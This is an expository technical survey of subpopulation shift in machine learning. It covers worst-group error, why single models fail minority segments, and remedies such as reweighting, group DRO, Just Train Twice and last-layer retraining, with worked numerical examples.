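# Segment-level performance under subpopulation shift: single models, separate models and refinement by segment

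## Groups, segments and worst-group error

Subpopulation shift is a change in the proportions of a population's groups between a machine-learning model's training and its use. Suppose a hospital trains a model on records in which one patient in ten is over eighty, and then opens a geriatric ward. Patients over eighty now make up a larger share of the total, but they are the same sort of patients as before, and their symptoms point to the same illnesses. If the model was always less accurate for them than for younger patients, its average accuracy now falls, even though the model has not changed.

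Researchers have studied this problem under several headings, and *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) brings work on misleading correlations, fairness and rare classes together under one name. The problem is hard to fix because there is a trade-off between using one model and using separate models. A global model, which is fitted to all the data and used for everyone, can be wrong for a part of the population that follows a different pattern. A separate model for that part avoids this mistake, but it has only that part's examples to learn from, and they may be too few. Intermediate methods give weak groups more weight in training, let the models of different parts share data, or keep the global model and change only some of its predictions.

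### The mixture and the worst group

Divide the population into groups and give each a number g. Let P_g be the distribution of examples in group g, meaning which inputs occur there and which outcomes go with them. The training data are then a mixture

P = Σ_g α_g P_g,

where α_g is the share of group g in training and the shares sum to one. The data in deployment are another mixture of the same groups,

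Q = Σ_g β_g P_g.

Under subpopulation shift, the training and test data contain the same groups, and only the groups' weights differ. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) define the term this way in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*. The definition excludes entirely new groups and changes within a group, such as a disease that begins to show new symptoms. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, treats wildlife-camera photographs from new places as a separate problem from a changed balance among familiar places. The distinction is not always clear, because a group may be so rare in the training data that it is effectively new.

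The error of a model f on group g, written R_g(f), is the share of that group's examples that f predicts wrongly. The average training error is Σ_g α_g R_g(f), where α_g is group g's share of the training data. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard way to train a model, picks the model with the lowest average loss over all training examples, where the loss is a numerical penalty for a bad prediction, so each group counts in proportion to its share. A group that supplies one per cent of the data can add at most one percentage point to the average error, even if the model gets every member of it wrong. This is why ERM can combine high overall accuracy with low accuracy on rare groups, as *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) observes.

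Suppose a model has 95% average accuracy but only 50% accuracy on a minority that makes up a tenth of the population. The minority accounts for all 5 points of average error (0.1 × 50), so the model must be perfect on the other nine tenths. If the minority grows to half of the population, accuracy falls to 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50 = 75%. For two groups, Kim and colleagues prove that the change in average error equals the change in the weak group's share times the gap between the two groups' errors. Here that is 0.4 × 50 = 20 points. If the minority shrinks instead, average accuracy improves even though the model has not changed.

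Developers seldom know β in advance. A cautious developer could look for the model whose error is lowest under the least favourable β, which sounds like a search through infinitely many possible futures. Two lines reduce it to a single number. For any weights β,

Σ_g β_g R_g(f) ≤ Σ_g β_g max_h R_h(f) = max_h R_h(f),

and the two ends are equal when β puts all its weight on the worst group.

The error under the worst possible mix of groups therefore equals the error on the worst group, so minimising one minimises the other. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) adopts this objective, as does much later work. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the evaluated groups. Worst-group error is 100% minus this accuracy. In the example above, both are 50%.

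Worst-group accuracy is rather pessimistic as insurance, because it guards against a deployment in which everyone belongs to the weakest group. That may never happen, and a developer who knew β could weight the groups accordingly. But worst-group accuracy also measures how accurate the model is today for the people it serves worst, which requires no forecast.

The distance between the two numbers can be very large. Sagawa and colleagues trained neural networks by ERM on three datasets:

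| Task | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (type of bird in a photograph) | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA (hair colour of celebrities) | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI (whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral to another) | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Newer models also do much worse on some groups than on average. Kim and colleagues tested TabPFN-3, a large pretrained model for tabular data, in a simulation where the majority groups supplied 90% of the training data but all groups were equally common in the test data. Accuracy was about 66% averaged over the groups and about 31% on the worst group.

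### Four kinds of shift

The mixture formula describes what changes without describing why a model should suffer from it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, go a step further by splitting each input x into core features, which really do indicate the label y, and attributes a, such as the background of a photograph, which do not. Bayes' rule then gives

P(y | x) = [P(x_core | y) / P(x_core)] × [P(a | y, x_core) / P(a | x_core)] × P(y).

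The first factor is the evidence from the core features, which Yang and colleagues assume stays the same in deployment. The second is the extra evidence that the attribute seems to give about the label, and the third is how common the label is. Skewed training data distort the second or third factor, which yields four basic types of shift.

A **spurious correlation** is an association between an attribute and the label that holds in training but may not hold in deployment. In the Waterbirds photographs, most waterbirds appear in front of water, so a model can do well in training by recognising water but misclassify a waterbird in a field.

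Under **attribute imbalance**, some values of an attribute are much rarer in the training data than others, whatever the label. For example, CivilComments is a dataset of online comments that a model classifies as toxic or harmless. The comments mention some demographic groups far less often than others, so the model has few examples of those groups to learn from.

**Class imbalance** means that some labels are more common than others. Yang and colleagues use a set of clinical notes from which a model predicts whether the patient dies. Fewer patients die than survive, so the third factor pulls predictions towards survival.

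The last type is an **attribute unseen in training**, which Yang and colleagues call attribute generalisation. In the image collection Living17, for example, the test pictures show subtypes of each class that are absent from the training pictures. In the mixture notation, α_g = 0 while β_g > 0. The worst-group formula still holds, but it is of little use because a developer with no examples of a group cannot measure R_g. *WILDS* does not count this case as subpopulation shift.

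Real datasets can combine several types of subpopulation shift. Yang and colleagues find spurious correlations, attribute imbalance and class imbalance together in Waterbirds. They list MultiNLI under attribute imbalance alone, whereas Sagawa and colleagues treated it as an example of spurious correlation, since words like "never" tend to accompany contradictions in its training data. How a dataset is classified is therefore partly a matter of judgment. The distinction still matters because the training methods that Yang and colleagues tested helped against spurious correlations and class imbalance but did little for attribute imbalance and attribute generalization.

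### Groups and segments

A group is a subpopulation used to evaluate a model. It may be defined by attributes, the label, or both. A segment is a part of the population that the developer can recognise from the inputs at prediction time and can therefore assign a model to. The language of a message can define a segment, as can the hospital that sends a scan. Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026), in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning*, consider only groups that can be recognised this way, since each is a subset of the input space. Every segment can serve as a group, but some groups are not segments because the developer cannot recognise them from the inputs.

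Waterbirds is the standard example. Sagawa and colleagues placed photographs of birds on backgrounds of land or water, giving four groups defined by bird type and background. Of the 4,795 training images, 56 show a waterbird on land. The background is visible in the image, but the bird type is what the model has to predict, so a system can't route waterbirds on land to their own model without first solving the task.

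"Pictures with a land background" is a valid segment, though. It contains 3,498 landbirds as well as the 56 waterbirds. A model that labels every bird on land a landbird is right on 98.4% of the segment but wrong on every waterbird. High accuracy in every segment therefore does not guarantee high accuracy in every group.

Research papers often define groups by combining an attribute with the true label. In their tests on tabular data, Kim and colleagues pair each binary attribute with the binary label to get four groups. Accuracy on the group with attribute a and true label y is the share of its members for whom the model predicts y. Making the model more likely to predict y will raise accuracy on that group and tend to lower it for people with the same attribute and the other label.

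There is also a middle case, in which the attribute exists but the model does not get it. The CivilComments task in *WILDS* requires high accuracy on each demographic group, but the model is not given the group at test time. In other applications the group comes with the input, so whether a group is a segment can depend on the deployment as much as on who is in the group.

Sometimes nobody has identified the vulnerable group in advance. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) study a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, and find that its errors differ widely across combinations of age and race in ways that neither attribute reveals alone. They replace the list of groups with a minimum size, say 5% of the population, and measure the model's error on the worst subpopulation of at least that size. This amounts to ranking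 people by the model's expected error given their attributes and averaging over the 5% with the highest expected error.

### Error that no model can remove

A group's error can be high because its outcomes depend on chance or on things that nobody recorded, so high error alone does not show that a better model is possible. In the earlier example, the model has 50% accuracy on the minority. If the minority's outcomes are fair coin tosses, every model is wrong half the time, and retraining will not help. If some model of the same kind could reach 90% on the minority, the present model's accuracy there is 40 points lower than it could be. The raw error is the same in both cases, and overall accuracy falls to 75% in both when the minority grows.

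Excess error tells them apart. For a class F of models, such as all linear models, it is

E_g(f) = R_g(f) − min R_g(f′) over all f′ in F,

the model's error on the group minus the lowest error that any model of the same class could reach there. Sun and colleagues stress that the best model for one group is often a poor one for another, so there may be no model in F with zero excess error everywhere.

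Two groups of patients from the same population can have different floors, or lowest reachable losses, only because the hospital ran more tests on one of them. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) considers patients who have had different combinations of medical tests and proves that extra tests can never raise the floor, provided the model class can ignore them. When floors differ in this way, a training method that prioritizes the highest raw loss may focus on the patients with the least informative records.

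*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives a small numerical example of the damage. In one group, every outcome is 0.1. In the other, the outcome is 0 or 1 with equal chance. A model is a single guess at the outcome, chosen from two allowed values, and the loss is the squared difference between the guess and the outcome.

| Guess | Loss, constant group | Loss, coin-toss group | Worst loss | Worst excess loss |
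|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The worst-group rule selects the guess of 0.6 because it has the lowest worst-group raw loss. But 0.25 of the loss in the coin-toss group is the coin's own variance, which no guess can remove. Choosing 0.6 lowers the loss in that group by only 0.03 and raises it in the other group by 0.21.

Agarwal and Zhang acknowledge that excess error is not always the better guide, and they construct an example with two serious candidates. The first has a loss of 0.5 on the first group and 0.9 on the second, while the second has slightly over 0.5 on the first group and 0.4 on the second. Most people would choose the second candidate, as the raw worst-group rule does, but the excess rule chooses the first. This happens because a third model has zero loss on the first group, though it performs very badly on the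 second. Measured against that model, both candidates have such a large excess error on the first group that the slight difference between them there decides the choice.

The floor can't be observed directly, so Konti and colleagues estimate it by fitting models to part of a group's data and testing them on the rest. They then subtract a margin for uncertainty, which is larger for smaller groups. The floor also depends on F and on the recorded inputs, so zero excess error means only that this kind of model can do no better with this information. A richer model or an additional input, such as another blood test, might reduce the error further.

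### Averages and error bars

A micro average scores all predictions together, so large groups dominate. A macro average scores each group separately and then takes the plain mean of those scores. For the model that is 100% accurate on nine tenths of the population and 50% accurate on the rest, the micro average is 95% and the macro average is (100 + 50) / 2 = 75%. The macro average matches the 75% accuracy after the shift because it is the accuracy in a population where all groups are equally common. Pan and colleagues use this measure and call it adjusted accuracy.

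The same distinction applies to classes. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) works through an example of 100 cases in three classes, of which a model gets 80 right, so the micro average is 80.0%. Macro recall, the average across classes of the share of each class's cases that the model finds, is only 74.4%, because the model finds just half of the cases in one class. A macro average can still hide a bad group among several good ones. The 66% for TabPFN-3 was a macro average, and the worst group scored 31%.

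Both the macro average and the worst-group score depend heavily on small groups, whose scores are noisy. If a model has accuracy p on n independent test cases, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 80% accuracy on 50 cases, this is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.057. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 11 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 69% or as high as 91%. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox for this kind of analysis, uses the Wilson interval for accuracies. This interval behaves better in small samples and here runs from about 67% to 89%. Halving the margin requires four times as many cases, and a margin of two points would require about 1,500 cases.

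The worst-group score also tends to be too low, because it is the minimum of several noisy measurements. If a model has a true accuracy of 80% on each of ten groups, and each group has 50 test cases, the lowest of the ten measured scores will average about 71%. A developer who takes that figure at face value will try to improve the model on a group where it does as well as on the others.

Finer groups make these problems worse, because combining several attributes multiplies the number of groups and leaves few cases in each. According to *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024), evaluators tend to leave out the smallest groups or merge them into a category such as "other", whose members may have little in common. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*,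 find that estimates from a group's own labels are imprecise when labels are few, and they get better estimates by also using information from other groups. The crudest way to do this is to give every group the overall mean, which *SureMap* (2024) includes among its baselines. The overall mean is biased unless all groups truly perform the same, but with few cases per group it can be closer to the truth than each group's own score because it varies much less.

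## Why one model can fail a segment

A model can score low on one segment for several reasons, which call for different remedies. The segment may have its own labelling rule, a relation between inputs and outcome that differs from the majority's. It may have too few examples, or the model may rely on a feature that predicts the outcome only for the majority. The recorded inputs may also predict the outcome less well in this segment than elsewhere, in which case refitting the model will not help.

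### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, separate the causes by splitting a group's expected error into three parts. Imagine drawing many training sets of the same size from the same population and fitting a model to each. For any one person, the models' predictions scatter around an average prediction. With squared error, the noise is the error that the best possible prediction would still make, given the recorded inputs. The bias is the squared distance between the average prediction and that best one, and the variance is how far single predictions typically fall from their average, again squared. Averaged over the members of group g, these add up to the expected error:

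R_g = N_g + B_g + V_g.

The gap between two groups is then the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance. A large difference in bias probably means the model class is not flexible enough to fit both groups. A difference in variance suggests that one group has too few examples for such a flexible model, and a difference in noise means that the developer needs to measure something new about people. Reliance on the majority's feature mostly counts as bias, because a new training set with the same imbalance would lead to the same mistakes.

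Classification error can be split in a similar way, but here variance can lower the error. Where most of the models pick the wrong class, a model that disagrees with them may be right.

Developers can estimate variance by bootstrapping, which means retraining the model on random resamples of the data and measuring how much its predictions change. Bias and noise are harder to estimate because, as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out, the best possible predictor is usually unknown. But noise does not depend on the model, so it cancels when a developer compares two models on the same group.

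A learning curve, which plots a group's error against the number n of training examples, can also help separate variance from bias and noise. Chen and colleagues fit curves of the form αn^(−β) + δ. The first term shrinks as n grows, while δ is the noise plus any bias that would remain with unlimited data. A curve that is still falling suggests variance. If it has flattened at a high error, the problem is bias or noise, and trying a richer model or a separate one can help tell which. Estimates of δ are unreliable, though, because the first term dominates at realistic sample sizes.

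### Conflicting labelling rules

In a simple example, the damage from conflicting rules can be worked out exactly. A population has two segments, A with 90% of the people and B with 10%. Each person has 20 features, which are independent standard normal variables in both segments. The outcome for a person in segment s is

y = x·θ_s + ε,

where x is the list of features, θ_s is the segment's vector of coefficients and ε is noise with variance 1. The squared distance between the two coefficient vectors, ‖θ_A − θ_B‖², is 0.5.

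A linear model with coefficients θ misses the outcome by x·(θ_s − θ) + ε. Since the features are independent and have variance 1, its mean squared error in segment s is

R_s(θ) = 1 + ‖θ − θ_s‖².

The 1 is noise and the rest is excess error. Pooled least squares, which is ERM with squared error on everyone's data, approaches the θ that minimises

0.9‖θ − θ_A‖² + 0.1‖θ − θ_B‖²

as the data grow. Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.9(θ − θ_A) + 0.1(θ − θ_B) = 0, so

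θ = 0.9θ_A + 0.1θ_B.

The pooled model is therefore a tenth of the way from θ_A to θ_B. Its excess error is 0.1² × 0.5 = 0.005 in A and 0.9² × 0.5 = 0.405 in B.

| | Noise | Excess error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment A | 1 | 0.005 | 1.005 |
| Segment B | 1 | 0.405 | 1.405 |
| Average, 90/10 mix | 1 | 0.045 | 1.045 |
| Average, 50/50 mix, same model | 1 | 0.205 | 1.205 |

With the original mix, the average excess error is 0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.405 = 0.045, which looks harmless. If B grows to half of the population and nobody retrains the model, the average rises to 0.205. All of this excess is bias, so collecting more data in the same proportions does not reduce it. Giving B more weight in training would move the compromise towards θ_B and increase the error on A.

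The model's residuals, the differences between outcomes and predictions, can show such a conflict. If B's outcomes were merely noisy, B's features would not predict its residuals. Here the residuals in B equal 0.9x·(θ_B − θ_A) + ε, so with enough examples a regression of the residuals on the features would explain about 29% of their variance (0.405 out of 1.405). The same regression in A would explain about 0.5%.

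### The cost of coupling

Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017) give a more extreme example in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*. A single feature perfectly predicts a yes-or-no outcome in two groups, but a positive value means "yes" in the majority and "no" in the minority. The most accurate linear classifier follows the majority's rule and gets every member of the minority wrong. Adding group membership as an input does not fix this, because a linear classifier has only one weight for the feature and so cannot do better than chance on both groups at once.

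Their measure of this problem is the cost of coupling. Let C be a class of models and ℓ_D(c) the average loss of model c in a population D. Let γ(C) be the set of all ways to assign each group its own model from C. The cost of coupling is

max over D of [ min ℓ_D(c) over c in C − min ℓ_D(γ) over γ in γ(C) ].

In words, it is the most that the best single model can lose to the best set of separate models, over every possible population.

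If this cost is some positive number φ, some group must lose. More exactly, there is a population in which, whatever single model c the developer chooses, at least one group has another model in C whose loss on that group is lower by φ or more. The proof is short. Take the population that attains the maximum, and let c_k be the best model for group k, ν_k the group's share and ℓ_k the loss on that group. By the definition of φ,

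Σ_k ν_k [ℓ_k(c) − ℓ_k(c_k)] ≥ φ.

The left side is a weighted average of what each group loses by sharing c. If that average is at least φ, some group loses at least φ.

In the running example, sharing one model worsens performance by 0.045 on average. B is the only segment whose performance drops by at least that much, and its drop is 0.405, nine times the average.

Dwork and colleagues prove that the cost of coupling is at least 1/4 for linear regression, linear classifiers and decision trees of limited size, even when the group is one of the inputs. For linear classifiers, the proof uses two yes-or-no inputs, one of which is the group. The outcome is "yes" when exactly one of the inputs is "yes". Within each group the other input determines the outcome, so separate models make no mistakes. A single linear classifier can get at most three of the four combinations right, so it is wrong at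 least a quarter of the time if all four are equally common. This is a worst case over all populations, so it is a poor guide to how much worse a shared model does in a typical one.

Some theory assumes that the class contains one model that is nearly the best for every group, which rules out the conflict between groups. Deng and Hsu (2024) drop this assumption in *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups* and allow the final predictor to lie outside the original class, for example by combining several models from that class in a tree.

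### When a flexible model escapes

A decision tree of unlimited size has no cost of coupling, because it can branch on the group first and then grow a different tree for each. A linear model can do something similar if its inputs include a yes-or-no variable for the segment and the product of that variable with each feature. In the running example, the variable alone would only shift all of segment B's predictions by a constant, which doesn't help because outcomes average zero in both segments. Adding the 20 products would give B its own coefficients and remove the conflict. But this amounts to fitting separate models, so B's coefficients would be estimated from B's examples alone.

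A more flexible model does not help if it is not given the segment and cannot infer it from the other inputs. In the running example, the features have the same distribution in both segments, so a person has a 90% chance of belonging to A whatever their features. The best prediction from the features alone is therefore 0.9x·θ_A + 0.1x·θ_B, which is what the pooled linear model predicts. A huge neural network trained on unlimited data would make the same predictions and have the same excess error of 0.405 in B.

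Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, analyse a similar population and describe the case where the groups have identical features as the worst for the minority. When the groups' features differ, a flexible enough model may be able to tell the groups apart and in effect model them separately.

Whether a conflict counts as bias or as noise therefore depends on what the developer has recorded. The extra 0.045 in average error looks like noise to an analyst who doesn't know that the segments exist, because no model of the 20 features can remove it. Once the segment is recorded, a better model could remove that error.

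### Too few examples

Even a model that could fit both rules may not have enough data to learn the rarer one. Signs of this are predictions that change a lot between bootstrap resamples and a learning curve that is still falling. Chen and colleagues trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) on US census records to predict whether a person earned over $50,000. The model missed different shares of high-earning men and women, and this gap shrank by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. In a test on book ratings, the squared error was 0.224 for reviews of books by male authors and 0.358 for reviews of books by female authors. Their analysis suggested that more reviews of books by the less represented gender might close the gap completely.

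However, scarcity alone does not reliably predict which segments a model will fail. Chen and colleagues also predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up only 3.4% of the data and White patients made up 71%.

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested whether more data from a subgroup improves a model's accuracy on it. They fine-tuned pretrained models on datasets of the same total size, varying one subgroup's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. For chest X-rays, accuracy on older patients was the same whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. For skin images, accuracy on images from one source was almost 10% lower when the fine-tuning data included none of them. Neither a subgroup's rarity in the original training data nor the model's initial accuracy on that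 subgroup consistently predicted how much the subgroup would gain from more data.

The gain did correlate with how far apart the two subgroups lay in the model's internal representation of the inputs. If the model represents them in nearly the same way, training on examples of one helps it about as much as training on examples of the other. Alloula and colleagues prove a version of this for fine-tuning that changes only the last layer, but their evidence that separation causes the difference in gain is still preliminary.

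A rare group can also suffer because training stops too soon. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) show that when the minority contributes little to the total loss, training first reaches nearly the same weights as training on the majority alone. The gradients near that point are tiny, so each further training step is small. In an image task with a minority of about 3%, they took a network trained only on the majority and continued training it on all the data. Its weights had to change by only 0.6%, but this took 469 passes through the data on average. A developer can check for this problem by plotting the minority's error during training, since the average error may level off long before the minority's does.

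Limited capacity can have a similar effect in language models. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) studies models trained on a mixture of web text and a small source that is dense in facts. A model of limited size lowers its total loss most by using its capacity on the web text, and it learns the small source only when the model's size or the source's share of the mixture is above a threshold. Below the threshold, adding a little of the source may bring no benefit. Tests on a small model can therefore poorly predict what a larger one will learn from rare data.

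### Features that work for the majority

A model may learn a shortcut, such as recognising waterbirds by the water behind them. A developer can check for this by measuring accuracy on the groups where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, or by removing the suspect feature and seeing what changes.

In 2020, larger networks seemed to make this problem worse. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained models of many sizes while weighting the examples so that every group counted equally. On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. Networks large enough to fit every training example had a worst-group error above 60%, although their average error was lower. On Waterbirds, the worst-group error was 26.6% for the best small model and 42.4% for the best large one.

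Sagawa and colleagues' explanation is that a large model can use the shortcut for the majority and memorise the few exceptions, which doesn't help it with new members of the minority. A small model can't memorise the heavily weighted exceptions, so it has to find features that work for everyone. Simulations supported this explanation. The harm from size disappeared when they replaced the misleading features with pure noise, and when they made the groups equally large.

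Later work has narrowed the finding. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, used plain ERM, without group weights, and found that larger models never did noticeably worse on the worst group. Larger pretrained models did better on the worst group in Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, a pretrained 152-layer network had about 18% lower worst-group error than an 18-layer one. These results are compatible with those of Sagawa and colleagues, who found that larger size removed much of the benefit of group weights, which plain ERM doesn't use, and that without weights the worst group did badly at every size.

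Theoretical results are also mixed. Maity and colleagues find that, in a simplified neural network that predicts a number, extra parameters reduce the minority group's error or leave it unchanged, even when both groups have the same features. In simulations of classification, extra parameters helped the minority group when the two groups' coefficient vectors pointed in broadly similar directions and harmed it when they pointed in broadly opposite directions.

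*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) compares the gap between two groups' errors under one pooled model with the gap under separate models. The pooled model can widen the gap even if the groups are the same size and there is no spurious correlation. Some gaps remain however many parameters the pooled model has. There is no general rule about how long to train, because stopping early can sometimes prevent the widening, but the minority in the experiment by Bachoc and colleagues needed much longer training.

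The broadest recent evidence is *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026), which tested 194 public models that classify pictures by matching them to written descriptions. The rank correlation between a model's number of parameters and its accuracy was 0.68 on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. The correlation between number of parameters and worst-group accuracy was 0.48 on CelebA, which has one misleading attribute, and only 0.05 on UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object such as a traffic light or a cow can mislead the model. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% had worst-group accuracies of 31%, 74% and 86% on UrbanCars.

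When Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size, the larger ones lost an average of 4.2 points of worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, but gains were almost as common as losses. The amount of training data was a better predictor than size, with a correlation of 0.41. Data quality also seemed to matter. Models trained on a filtered collection of about two billion images averaged 78.7%, against 54.1% for an unfiltered collection of similar size. These averages cover different sets of models, so filtering may not explain the whole gap, though filtered data also did better in closer comparisons. Larger models do not generally harm rare groups, even though the 2020 results might suggest they do, but developers can't rely on size to protect those groups.

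### Noise and missing information

If every reasonable model levels off at the same high error in a segment, the likely cause is noise. In the census data, Chen and colleagues estimated the lowest error any model could reach with a nearest-neighbour method, which checks how often people with similar records have different outcomes. Their estimates were 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. Such estimates depend on assumptions about the data, but learning curves extrapolated to unlimited data also suggested that a gap between men and women would remain, of about 4 points in the rate of missed high earners and about 8 points in the rate of false alarms.

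Chen and colleagues prove that when two groups differ in noise, a model can have equal expected errors on both only if it gets more information or has some bias or variance. The best possible predictor has neither bias nor variance, so its expected errors on the two groups differ by exactly the difference in noise. Forcing the errors to be equal without new information can therefore make predictions worse for the group that is easier to predict.

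A developer can decide what else to measure by looking for the kinds of people for whom the groups' errors differ most. Among managers and executives in the census data, the model missed 41% of high-income women but 16% of high-income men. In other occupations, it missed 54% of high-income women and 46% of high-income men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded variables may explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and that finer job categories might help.

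The recorded outcomes may also be wrong because somebody has tampered with them. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski and Severi, 2020) shows that altered training data can make a model fail on one subpopulation. According to *Fragile Giants* (2024), the attacker aims to leave predictions for everyone else unaffected. If the subpopulation is small, average accuracy hardly changes, so the developer will probably notice the damage only by measuring that subpopulation separately.

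## Changing the training of a single model

The simplest remedies keep one model and change how much each group counts in training. Developers need group labels only during development, if at all, because the same model makes every prediction. These methods can therefore help groups that are not segments, such as waterbirds on land.

Changing how a model is trained can make it rely less on a shortcut, but if two segments follow conflicting rules, the segment weights only determine how the error is divided between them.

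### Reweighting and resampling

Reweighting multiplies the loss on each example by a fixed number, usually one divided by the size of the example's group, so that all groups count equally. In the running example, each person in B, the 10% segment, gets nine times the weight of a person in A. As the data grow, least squares then approaches the θ that minimises

0.5‖θ − θ_A‖² + 0.5‖θ − θ_B‖²,

which is the midpoint between θ_A and θ_B. Since ‖θ_A − θ_B‖² = 0.5, the excess error is 0.5² × 0.5 = 0.125 in both segments.

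| | Excess error in A | Excess error in B | Average, 90/10 mix | Average, 50/50 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 0.005 | 0.405 | 0.045 | 0.205 |
| Equal weights | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

No linear model of the 20 features can do better for the worse-off segment. The distances from θ to θ_A and θ_B add up to at least √0.5, so the larger is at least half that, and its square is at least 0.125.

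Equal weights raise the average error for the original population. The pooled model's average excess error is 0.005 + 0.4b when B's share of the population is b, so equal weights give a lower average only if B grows beyond 30%. A developer who expects a particular share should use that share as the weight. If B will make up 30%, a weight of 0.3 on B gives an average excess error of 0.105, compared with 0.125 for both the pooled and equally weighted models.

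Resampling has the same aim but changes the data. Oversampling repeats examples from small groups, and undersampling discards examples from large ones. To balance Waterbirds, oversampling would repeat each of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land about 62 times. Undersampling would keep 56 images from each of the four groups, or 224 out of 4,795.

With unlimited data, all three methods lead to the same linear model, but with limited data they differ in random error. In the running example, giving the two segments equal total weight leaves as much random error from noise as an unweighted fit to 36% as many people, since 1 / (0.5²/0.9 + 0.5²/0.1) = 0.36. Undersampling keeps only 20% of the people.

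### Group DRO

Reweighting by size assumes that small groups need the most help, but the group with the highest loss may be a large one. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), the method that Sagawa and colleagues used in 2019 to minimise worst-group loss, adjusts the weights to the losses during training. Each group g has a weight q_g, and the weights start equal and always sum to one. Jeong, Kahng and Kim, in *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, describe three steps that the algorithm repeats:

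1. Estimate the current loss R_g(θ) of each group from a batch of examples.
2. Multiply each weight by an exponential function of its group's loss, then rescale the weights to sum to one: q_g ← q_g exp(ηR_g) / Σ_h q_h exp(ηR_h). The number η sets how fast the weights change.
3. Change the model's parameters a little in the direction that most reduces the weighted loss Σ_g q_g R_g(θ).

Suppose training in the running example has reached the pooled model while both weights are still 0.5. The total errors are 1.005 in A and 1.405 in B. With η = 1, the second step multiplies the weights by e^1.005 = 2.73 and e^1.405 = 4.08, which gives 0.40 and 0.60 after rescaling. The third step moves θ towards θ_B. If θ goes past the midpoint, A has the higher loss and its weight starts to rise. With small enough steps, the process settles at the midpoint, where the losses are equal.

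For convex losses that meet some further conditions, the algorithm is guaranteed to come within order 1/√T of the lowest possible worst-group loss after T steps. Making that guarantee ten times tighter therefore takes a hundred times as many steps.

Group DRO gives the same result as equal weighting here only because the noise is the same in both segments. If the noise variance in B were 2 instead of 1, B's total error could never fall below 2, while A's would be at most 1.5 for any model between θ_A and θ_B. B would always have the higher loss, so group DRO would keep increasing B's weight until the model reached θ_B. B's excess error would then be zero and A's would be 0.5, whereas equal weights would still give 0.125 in both.

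Another difficulty is that a neural network that fits every training example has almost no loss on any group, so the group weights have little effect. Jeong and colleagues therefore followed Sagawa and colleagues in adding a strong penalty on large parameters. In their tests, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 39.2% to 85.7%, while average accuracy fell from 95.9% to 93.7%. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 23.5% to 84.1% and average accuracy hardly changed.

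The advantage of adaptive weights over fixed ones is less clear. Across eight datasets in the same paper, worst-group accuracy averaged 57.6% for ERM, 67.4% for Group DRO, 67.8% for resampling and 68.7% for reweighting. The paper's own method, which gives each group its own classifier head on shared features, reached 69.5%.

### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice (JTT) doesn't use group labels in training. The developer trains a first model by ERM, then trains a second with more weight on the training examples the first got wrong. If the first model relies on backgrounds, many of its mistakes will be on birds in unusual places, so the extra weight goes to the groups on which it does poorly.

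This works less well when most errors come from noise. Suppose a developer flagged the tenth of people in the running example with the largest errors under the pooled model. Only about 16% of those flagged would belong to B, compared with 10% of the population. The other 84% would be people in A whose outcomes were unusual by chance.

JTT also depends on group labels in the validation data, the held-out examples developers use to tune settings such as the extra weight and to decide when to stop training. With those labels, its worst-group accuracy on CelebA is 81.1%. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) cites only 40.6% for JTT without them, below its figure of 44.6% for ERM.

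### Retraining the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) rests on the observation that a network trained by ERM often learns the core features even when its predictions follow a shortcut. The network may represent both the bird's shape and the background, for example, while its last layer gives too much weight to the background. The developer therefore trains the network as usual, freezes everything except the last layer, and fits a new last layer h on held-out data in which all groups count equally. Wang and colleagues write the objective as

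(1/|G|) Σ_g (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓ(h(z_i), y_i) + γ‖h‖²,

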